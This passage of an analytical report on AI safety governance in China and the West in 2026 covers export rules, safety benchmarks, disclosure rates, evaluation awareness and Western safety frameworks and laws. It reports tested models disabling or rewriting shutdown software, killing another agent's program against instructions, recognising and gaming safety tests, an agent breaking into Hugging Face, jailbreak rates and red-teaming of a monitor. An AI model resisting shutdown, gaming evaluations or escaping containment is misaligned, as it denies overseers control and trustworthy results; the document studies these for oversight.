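| Installed on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Published as open source | Automatic licence |
| Already public | Exempt |

As a safety measure, this arrangement is backwards. A Chinese company that wanted to install a restricted model at one foreign bank would need a licence that officials could refuse. If it published the same weights for anyone to use, including criminals, it would get a licence more or less by reporting the release. The arrangement makes more sense as industrial policy, because it protects the technology that companies sell without stopping them from giving technology away.

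Even if the licence is automatic, officials would learn of an open release from the company instead of from the news, and the ministry receiving these reports could later decide to take longer to process them.

The ban on malicious-code technology is harder to interpret. It might cover a general-purpose model that writes working attacks, in which case no licence would be available. Or it might cover only specialised tools and training methods, in which case GLM-5.3's successor could be released as before. The ministry says the scope is precise and limited and that companies can still export most AI technology freely, which favours the narrow interpretation. A Concordia AI headline described the draft as "not the end of open weight". GLM-5.3 itself is already public and would be exempt under either interpretation.

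### Moonshot and ByteDance

Two other Chinese companies took safety measures that autumn. Concordia AI reported on October 29 that Moonshot had restricted the use of Kimi for offensive hacking. Such limits can work well on Moonshot's own service, but they don't apply to the copies of Kimi K3 that other people already run, so for that model they came about three months too late. How much this matters depends on the model's ability. CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, well below the 54.4% that Z.ai reports for GLM-5.3.

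Concordia AI reported on October 15 that ByteDance had set up a new safety department. ByteDance's cloud business had signed the 2024 industry pledge, which calls for a specialised safety team, so the department may be a late or expanded version of that team. Its importance depends on whether its head can delay a launch when the product team objects.

Z.ai's delay applied to one model for two weeks, while a usage limit or a department can stay in place for longer. But the delay was the only one of these measures that applied before anyone could download the weights. A company that releases open models needs its strictest checks before release, because it can make very few decisions about a model afterwards.

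### Will Beijing close the models?

Webster doubts the common prediction that the Communist Party will turn against open weights because dissidents could use them. Anyone who wants to reach large numbers of people in China has to go through platforms that verify identities and monitor messages, and running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. If Webster is right, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which focuses on political content, has little reason to object to open releases.

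Webster takes a cyberattack on Chinese interests more seriously as a possible trigger. Because the state could stop a release, Webster infers that officials didn't consider GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. That may give officials too much credit. Without a frontier-risk evaluator, they can also let a model through because nobody has measured its risks. The Wire China also raises the problem of measuring dangerous capabilities, and argues that limits on openness may now be necessary.

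The reasons to keep weights open are strong and mostly commercial. Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% in a day when it released GLM-5.2, according to Fortune (2026). An analyst quoted by Scientific American explains that American export controls leave Chinese laboratories short of chips, so a company that can't serve every user itself can still gain influence by letting others run its model. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* lists a wider market for Chinese chips and the spread of Chinese technical standards to developing countries as benefits to the state. Two weeks before GLM-5.3 appeared, the Beijing city government was advertising GLM-5.2 in *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026).

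The Jamestown Foundation expects that Beijing may settle on "tiered governance", with stricter treatment for riskier models. This seems the most likely outcome because the export draft already applies only to particular abilities and leaves most models unrestricted. A general ban would do China considerable harm to address a problem that only a few models pose so far. But under a tiered system, somebody would have to decide which tier each model belongs in. If an attacker used a Chinese open model to shut down a Chinese hospital or power station, the government might act before those decisions could be made carefully.

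Critics in Washington argue that these releases already threaten American security. *Red Lines* calls Chinese advanced AI a "serious and growing threat". Seven senators have urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese models, and a defence bill ordered DeepSeek's models off Pentagon systems within 30 days, according to Lawfare. Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate* reports that the United States is threatening Chinese AI companies with sanctions and that Beijing has vowed to retaliate.

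This argument mixes two dangers that need different remedies. One is that an American company might send its data to China or depend on a model it can't trust. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy, told Semafor that what matters is who owns and operates the server. She is right about data, because a company that runs GLM-5.3 on its own machines doesn't send its data to China. The other danger is that criminals will use the model for attacks, and it appeals to them because they can run it on a private server. Sanctions and procurement bans might persuade American companies to avoid Chinese models, but they wouldn't remove copies from attackers' machines. Only the developer, or a government with authority over it, can keep the model from attackers, and only before the weights are public.

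## Safety tests and what the public is shown

A developer can keep a dangerous model from attackers only if somebody tests it before the weights are public. Several Chinese organisations now run tests that could identify such a model, including two institutes under the MIIT and a number of independent groups. Outsiders learn less than they could because state testers usually withhold the models' names and most developers publish no results of their own.

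### CAICT's benchmark

CAICT launched its AI safety benchmark in April 2024 and recruits companies for it through the AIIA. Jeff Ding, who writes the newsletter ChinAI, compared three Chinese safety evaluations in 2025 and found that CAICT's stood out for its regular updates.

Taking part is voluntary. For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register, scheduled the tests for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publicise the results. The five categories cover models, development platforms, applications, security tools that use AI, and infrastructure. A company could enter a coding model in one category and a smartphone in another.

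A certificate helps sell a product, so companies have a reason to register the products they expect to pass. They can keep a weaker model out of the testing round without anyone noticing. Even with a complete list of certificates, the public would therefore learn little about the models that most need testing.

CAICT's tests of open-source coding models found medium or high risk in 11 of the 15 it rated. The ratings, released in July 2025, covered nine models from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated the risk of one model as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Concordia AI reports that the full results followed in November.

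In one set of tests, people without expertise used ordinary language to ask the models for malicious programs. They got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without changes. When testers used more advanced methods to bypass the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. In another set, testers gave the models existing code and asked them to rewrite it for a harmful purpose, and the models resisted in 53.7% of cases.

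These findings are blunt for an institute whose ministry promotes the industry, and CAICT had them about a year before Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3. But neither newsletter names the two high-risk models, as is usual for CAICT. A business choosing a coding model therefore can't tell which two to avoid, and all three developers fall under suspicion, including the one that made the safest model. The results are also easy to miss. Ding concluded in 2025 that the benchmark was narrowing towards hallucinations, and later admitted overlooking the coding tests.

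CAICT does sometimes name a model. According to ChinAI, CAICT and Ant Group found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new type of content security risk. But CAICT didn't name the "domestic reasoning large model" whose rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it. A 200% rise is a tripling, which could mean from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%, so the figure doesn't show how often the model produced harmful output.

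The think tank CAICT acknowledges that Chinese and foreign benchmarks use similar methods but cover different subjects. Foreign benchmarks focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on compliance with Chinese laws, policies and values. CAICT, which gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority in late 2025, ranks risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology, according to Concordia AI. Catastrophes that seem unlikely therefore rank below frequent data leaks from chatbots.

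### A second benchmark under the same ministry

On July 13, 2026, another institute under the MIIT, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, announced that it was building its own benchmark for generative AI. It invited companies and experts to help, with applications due that Tuesday, apparently the next day. CAICT had already been running a standard testing platform for more than two years when the centre argued, according to Chen, that industry needed one and that existing frameworks couldn't meet the complex needs of safety governance.

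The new benchmark has six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Software will give models many unusual inputs while people supervise. The centre wants to reduce hallucinations, data leaks and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

The centre also plans for its benchmark to cover 31 risks in five categories. The filing standard has the same number of risks and categories, so the centre has probably adopted that list or one very close to it. If so, a company could use the benchmark to prepare for filing, but the benchmark would have the same gaps as the standard. "Value alignment" could mean that a model pursues the goals its users intend or that it upholds socialist core values, and the filing list includes only the second.

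Companies can help improve a benchmark because they know where their models fail. They also have an interest in tests that their models can pass. The centre could reduce that problem by publishing results with names attached, but the notice, as Chen describes it, is about recruitment and method.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI names models on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Its early findings covered 15 developers and four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It uses benchmark tests and red-teaming, and tracks each area with a Risk Index.

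According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families had consistently low indices in all four areas, although they include some of the world's most capable models. The index therefore can't measure dangerous ability alone, and safeguards must lower it. This makes sense for a chatbot on a company's own servers, where the risk depends on what users can get out of it, but less sense for open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards.

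The cyber-offence indices of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose sharply at first and then fell. The fall looks like companies catching up on safeguards after concentrating on performance, though developers can also improve their scores on known tests by training for them.

The same findings show that, over one year, the highest index any model had ever reached rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. Because this is a running record, it can't fall even if every new model is safer than the one before. The trends for each model family are better evidence of what most developers are doing.

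In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter of the year while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Incentives probably explain part of this difference. The filing tests count refusals, and a chatbot that gives instructions for a crime can embarrass its maker the same day. Chinese regulators don't routinely check whether a model resists being shut down, and few customers would think to ask about it.

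In the next update, on August 12, risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched the second version of the platform on July 19, so changes in the tests or the scale could explain some of the rise. An increase in risk is still believable, given the jump in hacking ability that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3 two days after the update.

### 31 results in 857 releases

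In October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis examined how often Chinese developers publish any safety results. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises the figures from a Reuters report.

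SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases, and nine of those results were available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 must have had some safety disclosure, but no result that SemiAnalysis could tie to the particular model. The disclosure could have been a general paragraph about safety training, for example, or a single score for a whole model family.

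| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A result for the model, available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A result for the model, but not by launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result for the model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The headline figure of 3.6% depends heavily on what counts as a release. Suppose the company behind Lantern, the invented chatbot, releases a new model in six sizes, each in a full and a compressed version. It tests the largest one thoroughly and publishes all the results. If each version counts separately, the company has published results for one of 12 releases, or 8.3%, even though it has tested the model that matters most. Companies with many small variants also count for much more of the total than companies with a few large models.

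The share of major models with a published result would be half if the 857 releases came down to 62 major models and each of the 31 results belonged to a different one. That is about seven major models per company in less than six years, which isn't absurd. The share could therefore be far higher than 3.6%, though this is the most generous case, and it assumes that no company published results for two versions of the same model.

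The low number of safety results available by launch is much harder to explain away, because it does not depend on how the releases are grouped. Nine companies produced only nine such results in almost six years. A customer deciding whether to adopt a new model, or an official deciding whether to worry about it, would almost never have had a safety result from the developer on the day of release.

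The period covered also matters, because a language model from 2021 couldn't write a working attack on a modern browser, so the lack of a hacking test for it isn't a serious failing. A count of 2026 alone would be a fairer measure of how companies treat frontier risk, and would probably produce a higher share.

### What the count can't settle

SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, so its figure doesn't show how far they trail Western ones. When the leading American developers release a flagship model, they usually publish a system card describing how they tested it and what they found. But Western companies also release small and experimental models with very little documentation, so the same method would give them a figure well below 100%. A fair comparison would be based on what each company had published by the time it launched its most capable model of the past year.

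China Economic Review points out that companies may also have tested many of the 813 models privately. Companies with public chatbots must have tested at least the finished service, because filing requires it. Regulators therefore hold many test results that the public never sees. The CAC publishes the names of services that have passed but not their scores, which would reveal little about frontier risks anyway.

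What counts as a safety result depends on what the reader wants to know. The hacking scores on GLM-5.3's model card would count for someone asking how dangerous the model could be, but not for someone asking how safe it is to use. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, describes the 3.6% as the share of releases with a safety report from the developer, which is a stricter requirement than having a safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to a model.

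The count covers only what developers disclose about their own models. Other organisations have published results for some of the same models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba in 2025. Readers could get a fair picture of DeepSeek's models from such outside tests, with almost no information from DeepSeek itself.

The companies' record is still poor. Seven of the nine companies in the count had signed the December 2024 pledge, ByteDance through its cloud business, and so had promised to tell the public about each model's abilities, limits and risks. Eighteen companies reported to CAICT on their safety practices in July 2025, but a description of how a company tests does not replace the test results.

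### Tencent and DeepSeek publish more

Two of the nine companies published or commissioned far more in November 2026. Tencent released an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, including independent evaluations of frontier risks. According to Thorbecke, no other major Chinese AI company had done this before.

When Tencent (2026) announced the model on November 4, it planned to release the weights and system cards "in the coming days", so the card was late by SemiAnalysis's stricter standard. For an open model, the more important date is when the weights are released. If the card comes out with the weights, users can still read it before they install the model, but outsiders have no chance to object before the release.

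DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to test its V4 Pro model, on terms described in Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek couldn't review, revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed the fee in advance, whatever the outcome. These terms are good because they remove the temptation to flatter this model in return for payment, but Concordia AI still has a reason to please a client who might commission the next assessment.

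The assessment covers cyber offence, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It compares DeepSeek's model with its April predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In all five areas, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of both the best closed and the best open models. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA sequences.

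The safeguards on DeepSeek's model were a bigger problem than its capabilities. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External guardrails, which screen the model's inputs and outputs, restored 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With the guardrails on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open models, but they aren't included with the weights.

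This explains how DeepSeek's model could be less capable and still create considerable risk. Concordia AI likewise notes that a model with weaker dangerous capabilities isn't necessarily less risky in use. A single safety score for an open model can also mislead, because the same model has at least two scores, one for DeepSeek's own service and one for the copies other people run.

The timing was less impressive than the terms. The number 0813 presumably refers to August 13, 15 weeks before the assessment came out on November 26. The assessment could inform DeepSeek's next model, but it came far too late to affect the release of this one.

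Thorbecke sees these two cases as part of a wider change that also includes Moonshot's decision to reduce the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro and the new guardrails on Alibaba's flagship, whose more powerful version remains closed. Moonshot's and Alibaba's measures may well make their models safer, but they aren't disclosures, and a company can announce new guardrails without showing that they work. A repeat of SemiAnalysis's count would also show little change, since even ten new results, with no other new releases, would raise the total only from 3.6% to 4.7%.

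### Testing without permission

Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested a newer DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek gave the group no money, free computing power or special access, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Fangcun used the public API between October 4 and October 25. DeepSeek released the model on October 17, so the group had at most nine days to test it and presumably spent the rest of the time on earlier versions.

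V4.1 Flash was a sensible model to test because, in the week after its release, it was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models. Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of how an agent built on the model behaves, including whether it exceeds its instructions and evades oversight.

The new model did better than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including blackmail scenarios. But when warned that a shutdown was coming, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. In a separate long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions to leave that program alone.

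Concordia AI found something similar in V4 Pro. The model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. The two groups tested different models in different ways, so the closeness of 39% and 40% means little, but the similar findings make it less likely that either result was a fluke of one test.

One harmless reading of these numbers is that the model is trying to finish its work and the shutdown is in the way, which is also how the Fangcun researchers describe it. A model that allows a shutdown as soon as somebody tells it to probably has no strong drive to survive. This is less reassuring for a company running the agent, because users don't normally begin a task by giving permission for a shutdown, and the agent may disable the off switch even if it is only trying to finish its work.

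Fangcun's report also shows that Chinese experts can publish technical criticism of a named Chinese company, at least when it comes with test results and includes some praise. Fangcun named one of the country's most admired companies and published unflattering figures. AsiaOne calls the report an unusual public assessment of a domestic model by a Chinese group. According to Thorbecke, a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University also tested five leading open-weight models and found that the building blocks of a loss of control are already present and measurable.

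### Scorecards for companies and models

The Future of Life Institute's index is the best-known attempt to grade Chinese and Western companies together. It covers nine developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, and relies partly on what companies publish and on their survey answers. This is a reasonable way to judge whether a company keeps its promises, but a company that tests carefully and discloses nothing will get little credit, and one that overstates its safety work may get too much. Z.ai's changing answers about whether it had a safety framework show that such evidence can be unreliable.

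A tester can grade models without the company's cooperation, which avoids some of these difficulties. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a useful example of what CAICT could do. Gray Swan writes its own tests, keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them, and publishes a page of results for each model, with 78 available by late November 2026. In one test, single attempts to get past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time with Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

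Even clear numbers like these should be read carefully, because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 5.7% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. At 1.4% per attempt, the chance would be about 25%. Real attempts aren't independent, but a safeguard that looks nearly perfect in a table may still be weak against someone who keeps trying for a few hours.

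### Models that recognise a test

All of these results depend on a model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, undermines that assumption. This ability has risen quickly among Chinese models.

Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu with fictional scenarios that threaten a model's goals or continued operation. Anthropic originally developed the scenarios. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to near the American level within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect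 safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, but Constantin reports that these models do change theirs. In Chow's account, the laboratory's founder, Clement Neo, is more careful and warns that developers' tests might not reflect how a model behaves after release. Neo Research attributes the rise in test recognition to a general improvement in capabilities. More capable models are better at noticing that a scenario is contrived, so the rise could have happened without any developer training for it.

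When a model recognises a test, the measured rate of misbehaviour can be too low or too high. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 runs of a shutdown test, recognises the test in 600 of them and misbehaves in 100, a measured rate of 10%. If it behaved well whenever it recognised the test, all 100 cases came from the other 400 runs, and the real rate is 25%. But if a model treats the test as a story, it may misbehave because the story seems to call for a villain, and the real rate could be close to zero.

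Both recent assessments of DeepSeek found signs that the model knew it was being tested. Fangcun warned that it often seemed to know. Concordia AI found such signs frequently in the logs of two well-known tests, including the one on resisting shutdown, and advises caution about those results. The 40% figure for V4 Pro comes from the kind of test that models recognise most easily.

Tests of ability are somewhat more reliable. Although a model can fail on purpose, a high score for hacking is at least a sign of real skill, because a model can't write a working attack by accident. The main exception is cheating, which would make a model look better at the task than it is while showing a skill that the test wasn't meant to measure. Concordia AI noticed that DeepSeek's model tended to search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, although it found few exact shortcuts.

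Test awareness affects older results less. CAICT tested 15 coding models in 2025, before awareness rose among Chinese models, so their willingness to write malicious code was probably genuine. Comparisons over time are less reliable. Fangcun and Concordia AI both found that DeepSeek's newer models were safer than their predecessors, and the company may well have improved them. But if the newer models are also better at recognising tests, some of that improvement could disappear in ordinary use. Concordia AI also found in May that loss-of-control safety had stagnated, but for the same reason it may have declined.

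## Promises, enforcement and disclosure in China and the West

Western developers publish much more about their models than Chinese developers do, but they choose most of what outsiders see. Until recently their safety promises were voluntary too. California and the European Union now have binding rules for the most capable models, and New York's take effect in January 2027. Meanwhile, the leading American companies have made some of their promises more conditional.

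### What the leading Western companies promise

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped this unconditional promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, explains the change by arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace.

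The policy has four thresholds:

- A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
- A model can replace the few experts able to develop new weapons of this kind.
- People rely on an AI system so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results.
- Models can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, or automated research doubles the pace of AI progress.

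For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, which are far more demanding. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic recommends that every developer be able to argue convincingly that not even a state-backed team or the developer's own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plans for that stage are to research better security, log all its critical AI development, test its models' alignment and publish reports.

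Anthropic firmly promises to delay a model, if safety requires it, only when it is clearly ahead of every competitor or when all competitors with equally capable models have strong safety measures that Anthropic hasn't yet matched. In any other case, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of the risk of hacking, which none of the four thresholds covers. This release, one of the most cautious in the industry, was therefore a decision made outside the company's written thresholds, much like Z.ai's two-week delay.

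Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Some changes strengthened outside review, such as by letting the trust approve the reviewers. Anthropic had also guaranteed all staff with regular clearance access to fully unredacted risk reports, but another change reduced that guarantee to at least 200 employees. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led the February rewrite, argues that people had wrongly come to see the old policy as a promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. The 2025 wording could easily give that impression.

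Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company makes no hard commitment to reach them, but accepts that falling short would reflect poorly on it. Anthropic met at least one goal almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, when it finished an automated system in October for finding ways round its biological weapons safeguards.

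The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development as well. OpenAI reserved the right to relax these requirements if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, provided OpenAI announced the change. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

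Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets them for weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, and also discusses models that might undermine human control. When a model reaches a level, the company reviews the case for its safety before release. It presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if other developers adopted them too.

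All three companies can rewrite their frameworks without outside permission, and each makes some of its safeguards depend on what competitors do.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic's threshold for automated research was the first to get a thorough outside check. The threshold refers to "doubling the pace" of progress, which means making two years' normal progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power together normally have the effect of multiplying computing power by 9 in a year, doubling the pace would have the effect of multiplying it by 81.

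METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until late October 2026, interviewing employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power and how the company uses AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's main index of capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that it was very unsure.

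Readers can't check how METR reached its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers, which is a fair concern because a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would be valuable to rivals. But this reasoning also gives a laboratory a stronger case for hiding the evidence as its research speeds up.

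Anthropic's reports show why outside access was useful. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the document, where it put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

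METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early-warning threshold in July. METR (2026) was harsher in its review of the previous report, published in May. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey.

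Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models". The day before the filing, the company had judged, with stated uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the filing is about the direction of the company's research and the earlier judgment is about a single model.

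Anthropic must get an outside review whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses this threshold. If only future models cross it, the requirement doesn't apply yet, and METR's work so far has gone beyond what the policy required.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could catch up. The pause doesn't stop development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He also describes the company's new measures as voluntary, so Anthropic could choose to end them.

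### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI twice stopped work on unreleased models in 2026. On August 18 it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks after one of its agents broke into Hugging Face. Under OpenAI's new procedure, described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), monitoring software should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run.

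The second pause covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It lasted from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

These pauses are some of the best evidence that a Western developer will act at its own expense. Stopping a large training run leaves expensive hardware idle, and OpenAI's competitors kept working. But OpenAI needed the second pause because containment had failed again, only a month after it announced the new procedure. OpenAI also decided alone when it was safe to resume.

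METR's *Updates* records that one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new weaknesses. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

Both pauses concerned models that the public couldn't use. A Chinese laboratory in the same position would not have had to file anything, because the Interim Measures exempt internal work.

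### The new laws

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, was the first American law written for frontier developers. The legislature's June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that brought the law close to California's. The EU AI Act gives officials much stronger powers.

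| Law or order | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a risk summary with each new model, and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same companies | Similar, with incident reports due within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
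| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce severe risks, protect the models and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Developers of models that a classified test identifies as "covered" | None, but the government encourages up to 30 days' access before release | None |

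SB 53 makes a company's promise enforceable but doesn't specify what the promise must contain. California's attorney general can sue a developer that ignores its published framework, but the developer can still weaken the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The $1 million fine is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold. The European maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million, or 3%.

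Companies can limit their legal exposure by writing a separate compliance document. Anthropic states that it covers SB 53 in compliance documents outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May, OpenAI (2026) similarly published a Frontier Governance Framework for Californian and European law, and described its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond legal requirements. This is sensible, since few companies would make an ambitious promise if every shortfall could end in court. But a regulator would find the legal document easier to enforce than the more ambitious one.

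The EU AI Act also applies to Chinese developers that offer models in Europe, and its exemption for open-source models doesn't cover those with systemic risk. The Act may already have had an effect. Concordia AI's November assessment for DeepSeek has "Systemic Risk" in its title and covers weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, the four subjects the EU's code of practice specifies. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers 11 days before the apparent date of the model. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek paid for the assessment because of the Act, but the result would be more useful to a European regulator than to the CAC.

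Testing under the American order is voluntary and so far focuses on hacking. According to Asia Society, national security agencies lead the work together with CAISI, and the government keeps the benchmark secret in case it reveals attack methods. Five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, already let CAISI evaluate their models. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has also tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

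### What is promised, who can compel it and who sees the evidence

| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is promised? | Red-teaming, safety teams and "realistic" baselines, with no stop condition | Thresholds that each company chooses, with conditional promises to delay | Assessment and reduction of severe risks, by methods the company proposes |
| Who can compel it? | The CAC before a public launch, mainly on content | State attorneys general after a violation | The Commission, which can fine a company or restrict a model |
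| Who sees the evidence? | Mostly officials and state institutes | The public in redacted form, and selected evaluators in more detail | The Commission in full, and the public mostly in summary |

Lantern's invented successor, the model that can turn unknown flaws in power-station software into working attacks, shows how these answers combine. If its developer were a large company in California, it would have to summarise the risk in the report it publishes at launch, and regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from internal use. California's officials couldn't block the launch, even if the summary described a serious danger.

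The European Commission could demand the test results, run its own evaluation of the model and order the company to withdraw it. In China, the CAC could refuse to approve the chatbot, but its filing tests wouldn't reveal the problem, and the company might never have to disclose it.

The American government has some power to restrict a model. Asia Society reports that in 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, because it feared that foreign adversaries would get around the model's safeguards. The ban was much more forceful than anything in SB 53, but it had nothing to do with whether Anthropic had kept its promises. It protected the country from foreign users rather than protecting the public from the model itself. Beijing's draft export controls follow a similar logic.

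Disclosure in the West also depends partly on politics. In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out the executive order. By September, CAISI had published an evaluation of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. The US government may find it harder to publish equally blunt findings about an American company it relies on.

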